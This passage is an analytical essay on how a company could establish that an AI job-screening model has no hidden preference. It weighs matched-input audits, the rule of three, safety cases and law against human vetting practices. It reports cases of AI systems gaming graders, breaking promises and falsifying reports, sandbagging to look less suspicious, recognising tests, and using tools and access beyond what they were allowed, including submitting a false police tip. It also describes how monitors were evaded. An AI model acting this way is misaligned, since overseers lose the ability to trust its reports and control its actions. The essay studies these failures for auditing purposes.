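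They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the gap changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later versions were simply better at absorbing whatever the documents described.

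In a similar test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when it read the reverse. The early version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. A second test, in which the model could complete its task by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

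An auditor who tested the late version while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have seen a fairly honest model. Comparing the two copies shows that the honesty depended on that belief. This is close to the distinction in *Feeney* between acting "because of" an effect and acting "in spite of" it, and it is probably the most direct evidence of a model's objective in any of these studies. However, the versions of o3 were not finished products, the tasks all involved programming or similar work, and Højmark and colleagues apply their conclusions only to the settings they tested.

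Objectives that arise in training may be easier to notice because models sometimes write about them. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 wrote about what the grader would reward in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, whereas the AuditBench models rarely confessed. But the o3 models took actions aimed at the grader more often, in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts, so reading their reasoning alone would have missed some cases.

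The vendor could run a similar experiment on the screening model. It would train one copy on documents saying that the grader rewards high rankings for coaching subscribers while employers want the best applicants, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the first copy ranked subscribers much higher than the second did, the model would be following the grader's preference over the employer's. The company couldn't run this experiment itself without the right to retrain the model. It would also need the vendor to report the size of the gap, since a model can follow its grader's preference to different degrees, and more in some kinds of work than in others.

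## Clearing people and models before they are trusted

None of the company's twenty recruiters went through anything like these audits. The company read their applications, interviewed them, perhaps called a former manager, and put them to work. Nobody proved that they lacked a prohibited motive, and most employers would find it strange to ask for such proof. But a few jobs require something like a certificate before a person starts.

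### Security vetting

Someone who needs access to American government secrets fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with records and interview people who know the applicant. An official then uses published guidelines to weigh what they found. A large debt counts against the applicant because it would make an offer of money harder to refuse, even though it doesn't suggest that she has already sold secrets.

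In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base who lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance, largely because of past criminal convictions. The Court noted that officials may grant a clearance only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and that they should err towards denial. It contrasted this with the preponderance standard, which a review board applied to other dismissals. Doubt therefore counts against an applicant for a clearance, as it does against a vendor seeking a certificate under a high standard.

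The Court also called such predictions about people "an inexact science at best". Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while selling secrets to Moscow.

### Judging the risk of bias

Courts sometimes disqualify judges on similar grounds. A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his businesses. Before the appeal, the state held an election for its highest court. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help the challenger Brent Benjamin, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused three times to step aside, and voted in a 3–2 majority to throw out the verdict.

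In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Benjamin should have stepped aside. Benjamin had examined his own motives and found nothing improper. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, asked whether the circumstances created too great a risk of bias in an average judge. He considered the size of Blankenship's spending compared with everyone else's, its apparent effect on the election, and its timing, since Blankenship already knew that the appeal was coming. Kennedy did not question Benjamin's finding about his own motives or decide whether he was biased.

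Kennedy used an objective test because a judge searches his motives in private, may misread them, and leaves nothing that another court can easily review. The Court had taken the same approach in 1927 to a village mayor who tried liquor cases and received extra pay only when he convicted. It granted that some mayors would not let $12 a case affect them, but disqualified this mayor anyway.

In dissent, Chief Justice Roberts argued that a "probability of bias" is too vague for judges to know when to step aside. Kennedy replied that the facts were extreme and that the Court's earlier rulings of this kind had not led to many challenges.

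The company could ask Kennedy's question about its vendor without examining the model. It would ask whether the vendor sells anything to applicants and whether the people who trained the model could see who had bought it. If so, the company could choose another vendor or insist that no subscription data reach the model. But while it is easy to replace one judge in one case, a company that ruled out every vendor with a second product might have nobody left to buy from. *Caperton* also concerns interests such as money and gratitude, and the Court leaves ordinary prejudice mostly to statutes and codes of conduct. A model can learn an ethnic preference from its training text without anyone having a stake in it, so this approach is much more useful against the commercial preference than the ethnic one.

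### A rare fault and a fairly good test

Other employers try to detect the fault itself. Most American police departments give job applicants a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Council, a scientific body that advised the U.S. government, calculated what such a test could achieve among 10,000 employees, including ten spies. It assumed a more accurate test than the research supported, and considered two settings.

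| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee, so failing is respectable evidence of spying. But spies are so rare that only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. At the second setting, about one in 20 people who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. An agency could then announce that 99.92 percent of the employees who passed were loyal, although this is barely higher than the 99.9 percent of all tested employees who were loyal.

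The National Research Council concluded that federal agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees. It warned that spies might train themselves to beat the test, and that officials who trusted it too much might relax other precautions. If agencies used the test at all, a failed result should lead only to a closer investigation. Doctors can screen for fairly rare diseases because they often have a more accurate second test for patients who test positive on the first, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. The Energy Department later narrowed its testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

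A model is easier to screen than a person in two ways. First, once an investigator has a definite suspicion, a matched-input test can serve as the second test. Second, a false alarm about a model delays the vendor or loses it a sale, while one about a loyal employee could end her career, so the company can use the more sensitive setting for models. But the Council could assume that there were ten spies, whereas nobody knows how many screening models have a hidden preference, so a company can't work out how likely it is that a model that passed has none.

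### What trust in a recruiter rests on

The company trusts its recruiters mainly because of what it knows about people in general, not because of tests. Employers know roughly how often recruiters take kickbacks and what tempts them to, and a recruiter who was honest in her last job will probably be honest in the next. This experience supplies the prior odds discussed earlier.

Much less of this evidence exists for models, and an update can make it obsolete. Gao and colleagues found that successive OpenAI models differed in the direction of their racial bias, and Karvonen and Marks produced gaps of several points by adding a description of the company to the prompt. Reading a company's careers page would hardly change a recruiter's habits that much.

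The damage one recruiter can do is also limited. He might read a few thousand applications a year, and the other nineteen recruiters don't share his particular faults, while a vendor's model may read a million applications and treat them all the same way. But the company can restrict a model far more tightly than a person. A program that only receives an application and returns a number can't telephone the coaching firm or take files home. The company loses this protection if it gives the model a browser, an email account and permission to act.

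Penalties deter people better than they deter models. A recruiter who takes kickbacks knows he is risking his job, his reputation and perhaps prosecution. A model has no salary or career to lose, and although developers can penalise bad behaviour during training, in Google's accidental experiment the penalty mainly taught the model to stop writing about its shortcuts. The law can still punish the vendor, which should discourage vendors from building in a preference on purpose but does less to prevent one they never noticed.

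Finally, a recruiter's colleagues may notice that the recruiter keeps advancing clients of the same coaching firm. Developers can build a partial substitute for models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier reacts faster than a colleague could, but it checks only for certain conspicuous acts and would not detect a few extra points for coaching subscribers. Someone would have to compare the logged scores regularly to catch those.

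### What a clean record proves

The company has one kind of evidence about a model that it rarely has about a recruiter, which is a long series of tests. Suppose the model has made no bad decision in *n* tests. If *p* is the share of its decisions that are bad, and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5 percent and take logarithms:

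*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95 percent upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. (This doesn't make it 95 percent probable that the rate is below the bound, since that also depends on the prior odds.)

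After 10,000 tests without a bad decision, the bound is 0.0003, so the record is compatible with 300 bad decisions in a million applications. A single bad decision in those tests would raise the bound to about 470 in a million. The company would need three million tests without a bad decision to lower the bound to one in a million.

The same rule gives a looser but less alarming bound for a recruiter. If his last 500 decisions were all good, his rate of bad decisions could be as high as 0.6 percent, or three in his next 500. After *n* trials with no bad decisions, the bound allows about three in the next *n*. A recruiter's record is often about as long as the period his employer is worried about, but a model's tests usually cover a small fraction of the work it will do.

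The calculation suits faults that an investigator can recognise when they happen, such as sending an applicant's details to an outsider. A small bonus for subscribers is harder to count, because a model's answer may change at random when the investigator adds a subscription to one application. Only a consistent tilt across many pairs of applications, with and without a subscription, indicates a preference. The earlier formula for the size of a gap is more useful for such faults.

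### When tests don't resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the work the model will do, and that the model behaves the same way in both. If this is false, even a very large number of tests won't help. Suppose the model favours subscribers only in the month when an employer's contract with the vendor comes up for renewal. The company could run ten million tests in other months without detecting the favouritism. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a hidden behaviour that no efficient test of its outputs will find.

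Models also meet kinds of input that nobody thought to test. In earlier tests, models resorted to blackmail in invented office scenarios, and Anthropic later reported substantial progress on those tests. A newer series of case studies on Anthropic's alignment science blog covers different failures, including altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. A developer could not have predicted from a good score on the blackmail tests how a model would behave in these other situations.

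The hardest of these problems arises when a model can recognise a test, because it may then behave differently in use. Products far simpler than language models have done this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the pattern of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

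In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a pair with one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher probability about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the study's human readers.

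Models sometimes raise the possibility, unprompted, that they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model did so in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some tests, though not in the most extreme ways. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on the suspicion that it was being tested.

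Whether this year's models recognise a test seems to depend heavily on its design. Those that Vohra and Ravikiran studied mentioned a fairness test mostly when they saw copies of an application side by side. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean results are informative, and the bound rises from 300 bad decisions in a million to 3,000. If the model recognises every test, the results set no bound.

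The employers in the study by Kline and colleagues didn't know they were being tested, because the fictitious applications arrived among real ones. They couldn't behave better for the test, so the results are a fair sample of what they do. The company can come close to this with a screening model by running its matched-input tests on real past applications, through the connection it uses every day. Very little would then distinguish the tests from ordinary use.

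Agents, which browse websites, fill in forms and run programs, are much harder to test in this way, because an imitation of the internet is seldom convincing. They can also mistake real systems for part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation was misconfigured and the connection was real.

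Claude Mythos 5's actions in these incidents can't be explained entirely as an honest mistake based on a belief that it was in a test. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and took offensive actions anyway. Anthropic also found that the models never tried to hide what they had done and never pursued anything except the exercise they had been given.

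### Unintended actions on real websites

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider range of conduct. Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

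In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. On July 18, 2026, it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the submission as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

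Probably no one designing a test of Haiku 4.5 would have thought of a murder tip line. Running a model on real websites exposes it to situations its developers didn't anticipate, which no number of prepared tests can do. The model had been on the market since 2025, so this evidence came long after the decision to release it.

According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise finish a task. A persistent model may have no forbidden objective and be pursuing exactly the task it was given. A certificate that it lacks a hidden preference for subscribers could therefore be correct without showing whether it would submit a false police tip. Persistence hardly matters in a model that only scores applications, but an employer that lets an agent contact applicants or search for them online would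 need to test for it separately.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026. The review started with cybersecurity tests, later expanded to other runs with possible internet access, and was still under way in October. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had read or what share of runs contained such behaviour. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate how often the behaviour occurred or put an upper bound on it.

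Anthropic's earlier search for cybersecurity incidents shows how a review can miss things. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the scan had left out some transcripts with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

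Finding the four again is a useful check because it resembles an audit for planted objectives. But it does not rule out a search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents, since that search would still find all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). This is the same reasoning as the rule of three. The searchers also already knew what those four looked like.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour. Rijo writes that the tools blocked every case described in the report. Switching off access protects other people's websites, but it also makes the tests less like real use, so they may miss new unexpected behaviour of this kind.

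The screening company could monitor its model with less risk, because rerunning an application affects nobody. Suppose the model handles a million applications a year and the company reruns one in a hundred with the coaching subscription added or removed, giving 10,000 pairs a year. At the rates calculated for matched names, detecting a gap of one percentage point would take 1,800 to 11,900 pairs, or roughly two to fourteen months. Rerunning one application in ten would shorten this to between one and six weeks, during which the model would screen 18,000 to 119,000 people.

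## Developers' written cases that a model is safe to use

The company has to decide whether to install the model before it has any monitoring results. It may have matched-input tests, an audit, some measurements of internal activity and the vendor's account of the training. Somebody still has to explain why these findings together show that the model lacks a hidden preference, and under what conditions they would fail to show it. Engineers call a written explanation of this kind a safety case. Britain has required one from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Some AI developers now write something similar about their models.

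A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, the evidence behind each step, and the conditions under which the argument holds. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that a safety case must set out its reasoning clearly enough for others to contest it, but need not be a formal proof.

### A case about the coaching subscription

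The claim "This model has no forbidden objective" is too broad to test, because nobody can list every objective that users or the law might rule out. The vendor would have to name one. It could claim that the current version of the model, with the company's own prompt and settings, doesn't favour applicants for buying the vendor's products. It should also state a limit, for example that a purchase changes the share of applicants advanced by less than one percentage point. The claim has to cover every product, not only coaching, in case the model comes to favour applicants who buy whatever the vendor sells next.

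The argument then has to deal with each way in which the claim could be false:

| What has to be true | Evidence for it | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from the vendor doesn't raise an applicant's rank | Matched-input tests on past applications; job performance of people who scored just above the bar | A new model version, prompt or product |
| The model doesn't behave better because it recognises the tests | Tests sent through the everyday connection | Signs that the model can tell tests from real work |
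| The model doesn't have a preference that appears only in rare situations | Audits with known detection and false-alarm rates; training records; removing the subscription signal from the activations | Training unlike that of the models used to measure those rates |
| The company would soon notice a preference that the tests missed | Regular reruns of live applications | The company stops the reruns |

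The model's written reasons would add little support for the claim, but even one that listed a subscription as a merit would be strong evidence against it.

The claim holds only if the first three statements in the table are all true. If the company is 95 percent confident of each, and the statements are independent, it should be only about 86 percent confident of all three (0.95³). A company can therefore argue well for each statement and still leave considerable doubt about the claim. The fourth statement, if true, limits the harm that would follow from a wrong claim, but it doesn't make the claim more probable.

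### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for developers that use their most advanced models internally, often before anyone outside has tested them. They worry that such a model might sabotage safety research or copy itself out of the company. They propose that developers organise the evidence by asking whether the model can cause the harm unnoticed (means), whether it is inclined to (motive), and whether its access and the safeguards around it would let it (opportunity). They ask the same questions about employees.

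Harm requires all three, so the risk depends partly on whether they are independent. If a developer puts the chance of each at 10 percent, the chance of all three together is one in a thousand if they are independent, but 10 percent if they always occur together. They may not be independent, because a more capable model has greater means, its developer will probably give it more access, and it may be better at hiding its goals.

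Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken first, as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity are strongest when people regularly test the safeguards by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable and widely used model would already have the means and the opportunity. The screening model now has both. Adding a few points to a subscriber's score takes no special ability, and scoring applicants is its job, so a case about this preference has to rest almost entirely on motive.

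They call motive hard to measure, particularly because models sometimes behave well in evaluations while pursuing different goals elsewhere. Instead of direct proof, they would accept several kinds of indirect evidence:

- how the model behaves when it appears to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer, in what researchers call a honeypot test
- how it handles conflicting instructions, unfamiliar situations and long periods of working alone
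- cases in which it earned rewards in training without doing the work properly
- signs of deception in its internal activity
- any worrying behaviour in real use, even if nothing serious came of it

They also count serious misbehaviour by another developer's model as evidence, and want the developer to explain why its own model wouldn't do the same. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one model is some evidence that others share it. A court, by contrast, would not normally hold one employer's discrimination against another.

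The evidence about employees' motives is more familiar and consists of background checks, security violations and the number of people flagged as a concern. Delaney and colleagues concede that even the best vetting can't eliminate the risk from foreign agents.

They want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain any evidence it leaves out. If a serious incident or a riskier model undermines the case, they want the developer to submit a new case within 14 days. But they don't say how good the evidence of motive has to be. They also want the developer to show that using the model internally adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems, but they leave what counts as meaningful to judgement.

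### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily itself and offered to only a few customers. The update concludes "with moderate confidence" that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic already knew of one such propensity, which was that the model occasionally ignored its instructions in order to get past a technical obstacle. In fewer than two in a million responses, it was also dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice.

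Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues a bad aim in most situations, from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. A screening model would be coherently misaligned if it always favoured subscribers, but not if it favoured them only when the vendor's contract came up for renewal. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous but easier for an audit to find.

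The argument works by elimination. Anthropic's tests found no sign of a hidden goal, so the model either has none, concealed one, or has one that the tests never triggered.

Anthropic cites Mythos Preview's poor ability to keep secrets as evidence against concealment. In one test, models had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. It also failed to protect a password reliably over long conversations. This evidence is partly circular, because a model with something to hide might fail such tests on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out. In a different test, the model had several suspiciously good answers and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

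Anthropic relied mainly on records of its staff's real work with the model to make it less likely that the tests had missed a goal. Prepared tests were less trustworthy for this purpose because the model privately suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The most worrying behaviour in the early trials came from real use, not the prepared tests. But real use covers only what staff currently do with the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that a new tool or way of working could bring out behaviour it hasn't seen.

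Anthropic also discloses several flaws in its evidence. For example, a technical error in one phase of training let the program that assigned rewards see Mythos Preview's private reasoning in about 8 percent of episodes. Google's accident with Gemini showed how this can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview.

To test its audit, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after the model had worked through several sessions using the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic replies that its monitoring of live use did detect it, and that its staff don't currently use models in the way that would trigger it. Anthropic counts its earlier exercises of this kind as successes, although in one of them an automated auditor working alone missed three of ten planted quirks. The failure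 matters for certification because it means an audit can pass a model whose fault appears only under particular conditions.

### What "very low" means

Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", based on how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. Anthropic considered six routes to serious harm, such as tampering with the training data of future models. For each, it rated the model's probable lack of motive as at most a "moderate" reason for reassurance. The verdict therefore also depends on monitoring and human checks, and "very low" is not an estimate of the probability that the model has a hidden goal.

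Anthropic gives no percentage for "very low" or "moderate confidence", which makes the ratings hard to check or compare. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its document on Claude Mythos 5. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", while a later section said "very low". A reader could not have told from the evidence which rating was the mistake.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its risk rating to "low" in August. In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier documents, but judged these incidents more serious. They revealed no hidden goal, so they don't refute what Anthropic wrote in April about motive,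 but they show that a developer can correctly identify a fault and still underestimate how serious it is.

The August report also disclosed new flaws in the company's procedures. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, these included training directly on misaligned behaviour and an instance of unmonitored agents having access to sensitive resources.

### Outside reviewers

Anthropic gave the full text of the April update to an internal team that looks for weaknesses, and said that some outside reviewers would see it too. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system. The best strategy that a person devised got past the monitor almost every time. Anthropic responds that the model has no information about that strategy and would be unlikely to come up with it.

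The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos Preview for a tendency to sabotage safety research. In earlier tests of three older Claude models, the institute found no such sabotage, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success.

These outsiders tested parts of the evidence, but METR has also reviewed whole arguments. Its staff read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but in need of more analysis in places. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low. That finding does not concern hidden objectives, but it shows that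 a reviewer with access can reject a developer's reasoning even when the developer has published it at length.

Anthropic largely decides when such a review happens. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's policy requires one only when a model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and the company has "significantly redacted" the report. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request a review and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested one when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the accuser can demand documents and question witnesses even if the employer objects.

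### What laws and agreements require

None of the main laws specifies how probable it must be that a model lacks a forbidden objective. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk and requires the vendor to test it before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the vendor chooses the thresholds. In most cases the vendor also certifies the software itself, though it must be able to show regulators that the software complies. American discrimination law puts no such burden on the vendor. The Act also requires vendors to examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, which would help with the ethnic preference but not with the commercial one.

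The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, the duties for hiring software would start no later than December 2027.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission can fine them from August 2026. They must carry out adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, but the Act doesn't prescribe particular tests. An accompanying code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, requires them to justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. This is close to requiring a safety case, and the developer again decides what is acceptable.

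California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, require developers of the largest models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Its threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, far more harm than a hidden bonus for coaching subscribers would cause.

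Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have allowed courts to consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. A court may count a lack of testing against an employer, but the regulations don't require a test or define a passing result. New York City's bias-audit law specifies a calculation, the ratio of selection rates, but sets no minimum.

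On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A buyer that wants a definite standard will therefore have to write the objective, the tests and the required level of confidence into its contract with the vendor.

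## Arguments for an equal, a higher and a different standard

A vendor that receives such a contract may object that the company never asked its twenty recruiters to meet any level of confidence. Philosophers have debated similar complaints for years, but mostly about transparency, meaning how well outsiders can learn the reasons for a decision. Only part of that debate applies to proof of motive.

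### The case for an equal standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people demand explanations from machines that they have never received from one another. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later cite her income as the reason for approving the loan. A trial judge decides which witnesses to believe, and appeal courts rarely overturn that judgement, even though nobody can inspect how the judge reached it. Having to explain a decision to a group helps less than one might expect, because people can accept empty reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger go first who gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies".

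People usually explain their behaviour to one another in terms of beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, people accept that reason without asking what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues would want a similar explanation of a decision tool's result, such as which factors counted, how heavily, and what change would have altered the result.

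Asking for more than this can do harm. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that regulators must be able to require more transparent AI in safety-critical fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this could keep better tools out of the fields that would gain most from them, and leave decisions to people who couldn't meet the transparency requirement either. Psychologists quoted in the British magazine The Psychologist make a similar argument. The magazine's writer agrees, but adds that the algorithm must first be shown to be more accurate. The vendor would therefore have to show that its model chooses better than the recruiters did, which is separate from showing that it has no hidden preference.

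Some of the demand for a stricter standard may simply be distrust of machines. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people judged an assessment less fair if they thought an algorithm had made it, even when it was identical to a human one. This is a good reason not to rely on a feeling that models deserve more suspicion, though the feeling could still be right.

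Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on the stakes of a decision, not on whether a person or a machine makes it. For sensitive decisions such as parole, they want regular checks of the decision maker's performance. For trivial ones, they would accept a qualification or certificate obtained in advance. They would make an exception and hold machines to a higher standard where machines could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little point in adopting a machine that was no better. That exception may cover a good deal of hiring software, because if a vendor advertises its model as fairer than human recruiters, customers can reasonably hold it to that claim.

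The computer scientist Edward Felten argues in Princeton CITP's *Algorithms can be more accountable than people* that an algorithm's decisions can be easier to investigate than a person's. A person can lie about a decision, or honestly believe that a biased one was fair. An investigator can check whether an algorithm received an applicant's group membership, change the group and run it again, or collect statistics on its results. If outsiders can't do this, Felten argues, it is usually because somebody has chosen to keep the algorithm or its data secret.

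One reader of Felten's post objected that a 1 percent reduction in a group's chances would be hard to detect, especially if the algorithm inferred membership from other facts. Matched pairs can detect a gap that small, but the inference does make detection harder, because the investigator has to know which facts to vary. Another reader recalled an aunt, a biology professor, who had listed her students' scores and asked which weights would give particular students particular grades. The resulting formula would have been rigged even though anyone could have checked it.

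### Two arguments for a double standard

Two other philosophers defended a double standard in a reply published in 2022. Their first argument starts from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stabilising system relied heavily on a single sensor, which malfunctioned. Saying from the intentional stance that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down is true, but it leaves out the fault, a design that let one bad sensor bring down the plane. Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain's. People are therefore more responsible for what algorithms do than for what brains do, and should explain the algorithms' design wherever this is reasonably practical.

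This argument suits a stabiliser better than a language model. Engineers wrote the stabiliser's rules, but nobody wrote the screening model's, and nobody can find a preference for subscribers by reading its billions of weights. Both systems can be changed, however. Karvonen and Marks edited race out of models' activations, and Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs, neither of which anyone can do to a recruiter. A company can reasonably ask a vendor for such experiments, but that only specifies the kind of evidence it wants, and it still has to decide how probable the conclusion must be.

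Their second argument is that not every network can be explained in terms of beliefs and desires. A network that recognises dogs in pictures might rely on an odd combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. Any translation into ordinary language would be an approximation, and nobody could check whether it was faithful. The only explanation left would be one of the network's design.

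Language models have almost the opposite problem, because they produce plenty of ordinary reasons but those reasons may omit what mattered. The argument also complicates proof of motive, since attributing a forbidden objective to a model should help predict what the model does. If no such attribution improves the predictions, the model may still be biased, but there is no objective for a certificate to rule out.

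### Equally opaque, but less familiar

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, concedes that models are no more opaque than people but denies that they deserve the same treatment. Recruiters' thought processes are hidden, but they are fairly stable and similar across people. They are also safe in at least one respect, because no recruiter will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, a standard example of how a powerful AI might pursue a harmless-sounding goal. AI systems differ more from one another and change faster. Hill worries that they could invent new forms of racism and new ways to hide it, whereas human racism will stay predictable.

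Hill would not trust humans with decisions either if they were as varied and fast-changing as AI systems, and as indifferent to human concerns as AI might be. Some evidence supports the premise that AI systems are varied and fast-changing. OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to favouring Black ones, and other models treated applicants differently when the prompt described the employer.

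However, one version of a model with fixed settings may well be steadier than a recruiter who gets tired or changes his mind. Hill doesn't measure how stable, uniform or safe either group is, and whether screening models often have hidden preferences is an empirical question. If Hill is right, the company should begin with less confidence in the model than in a new recruiter. It would then need more evidence to reach the same level of confidence, but that level wouldn't have to be higher.

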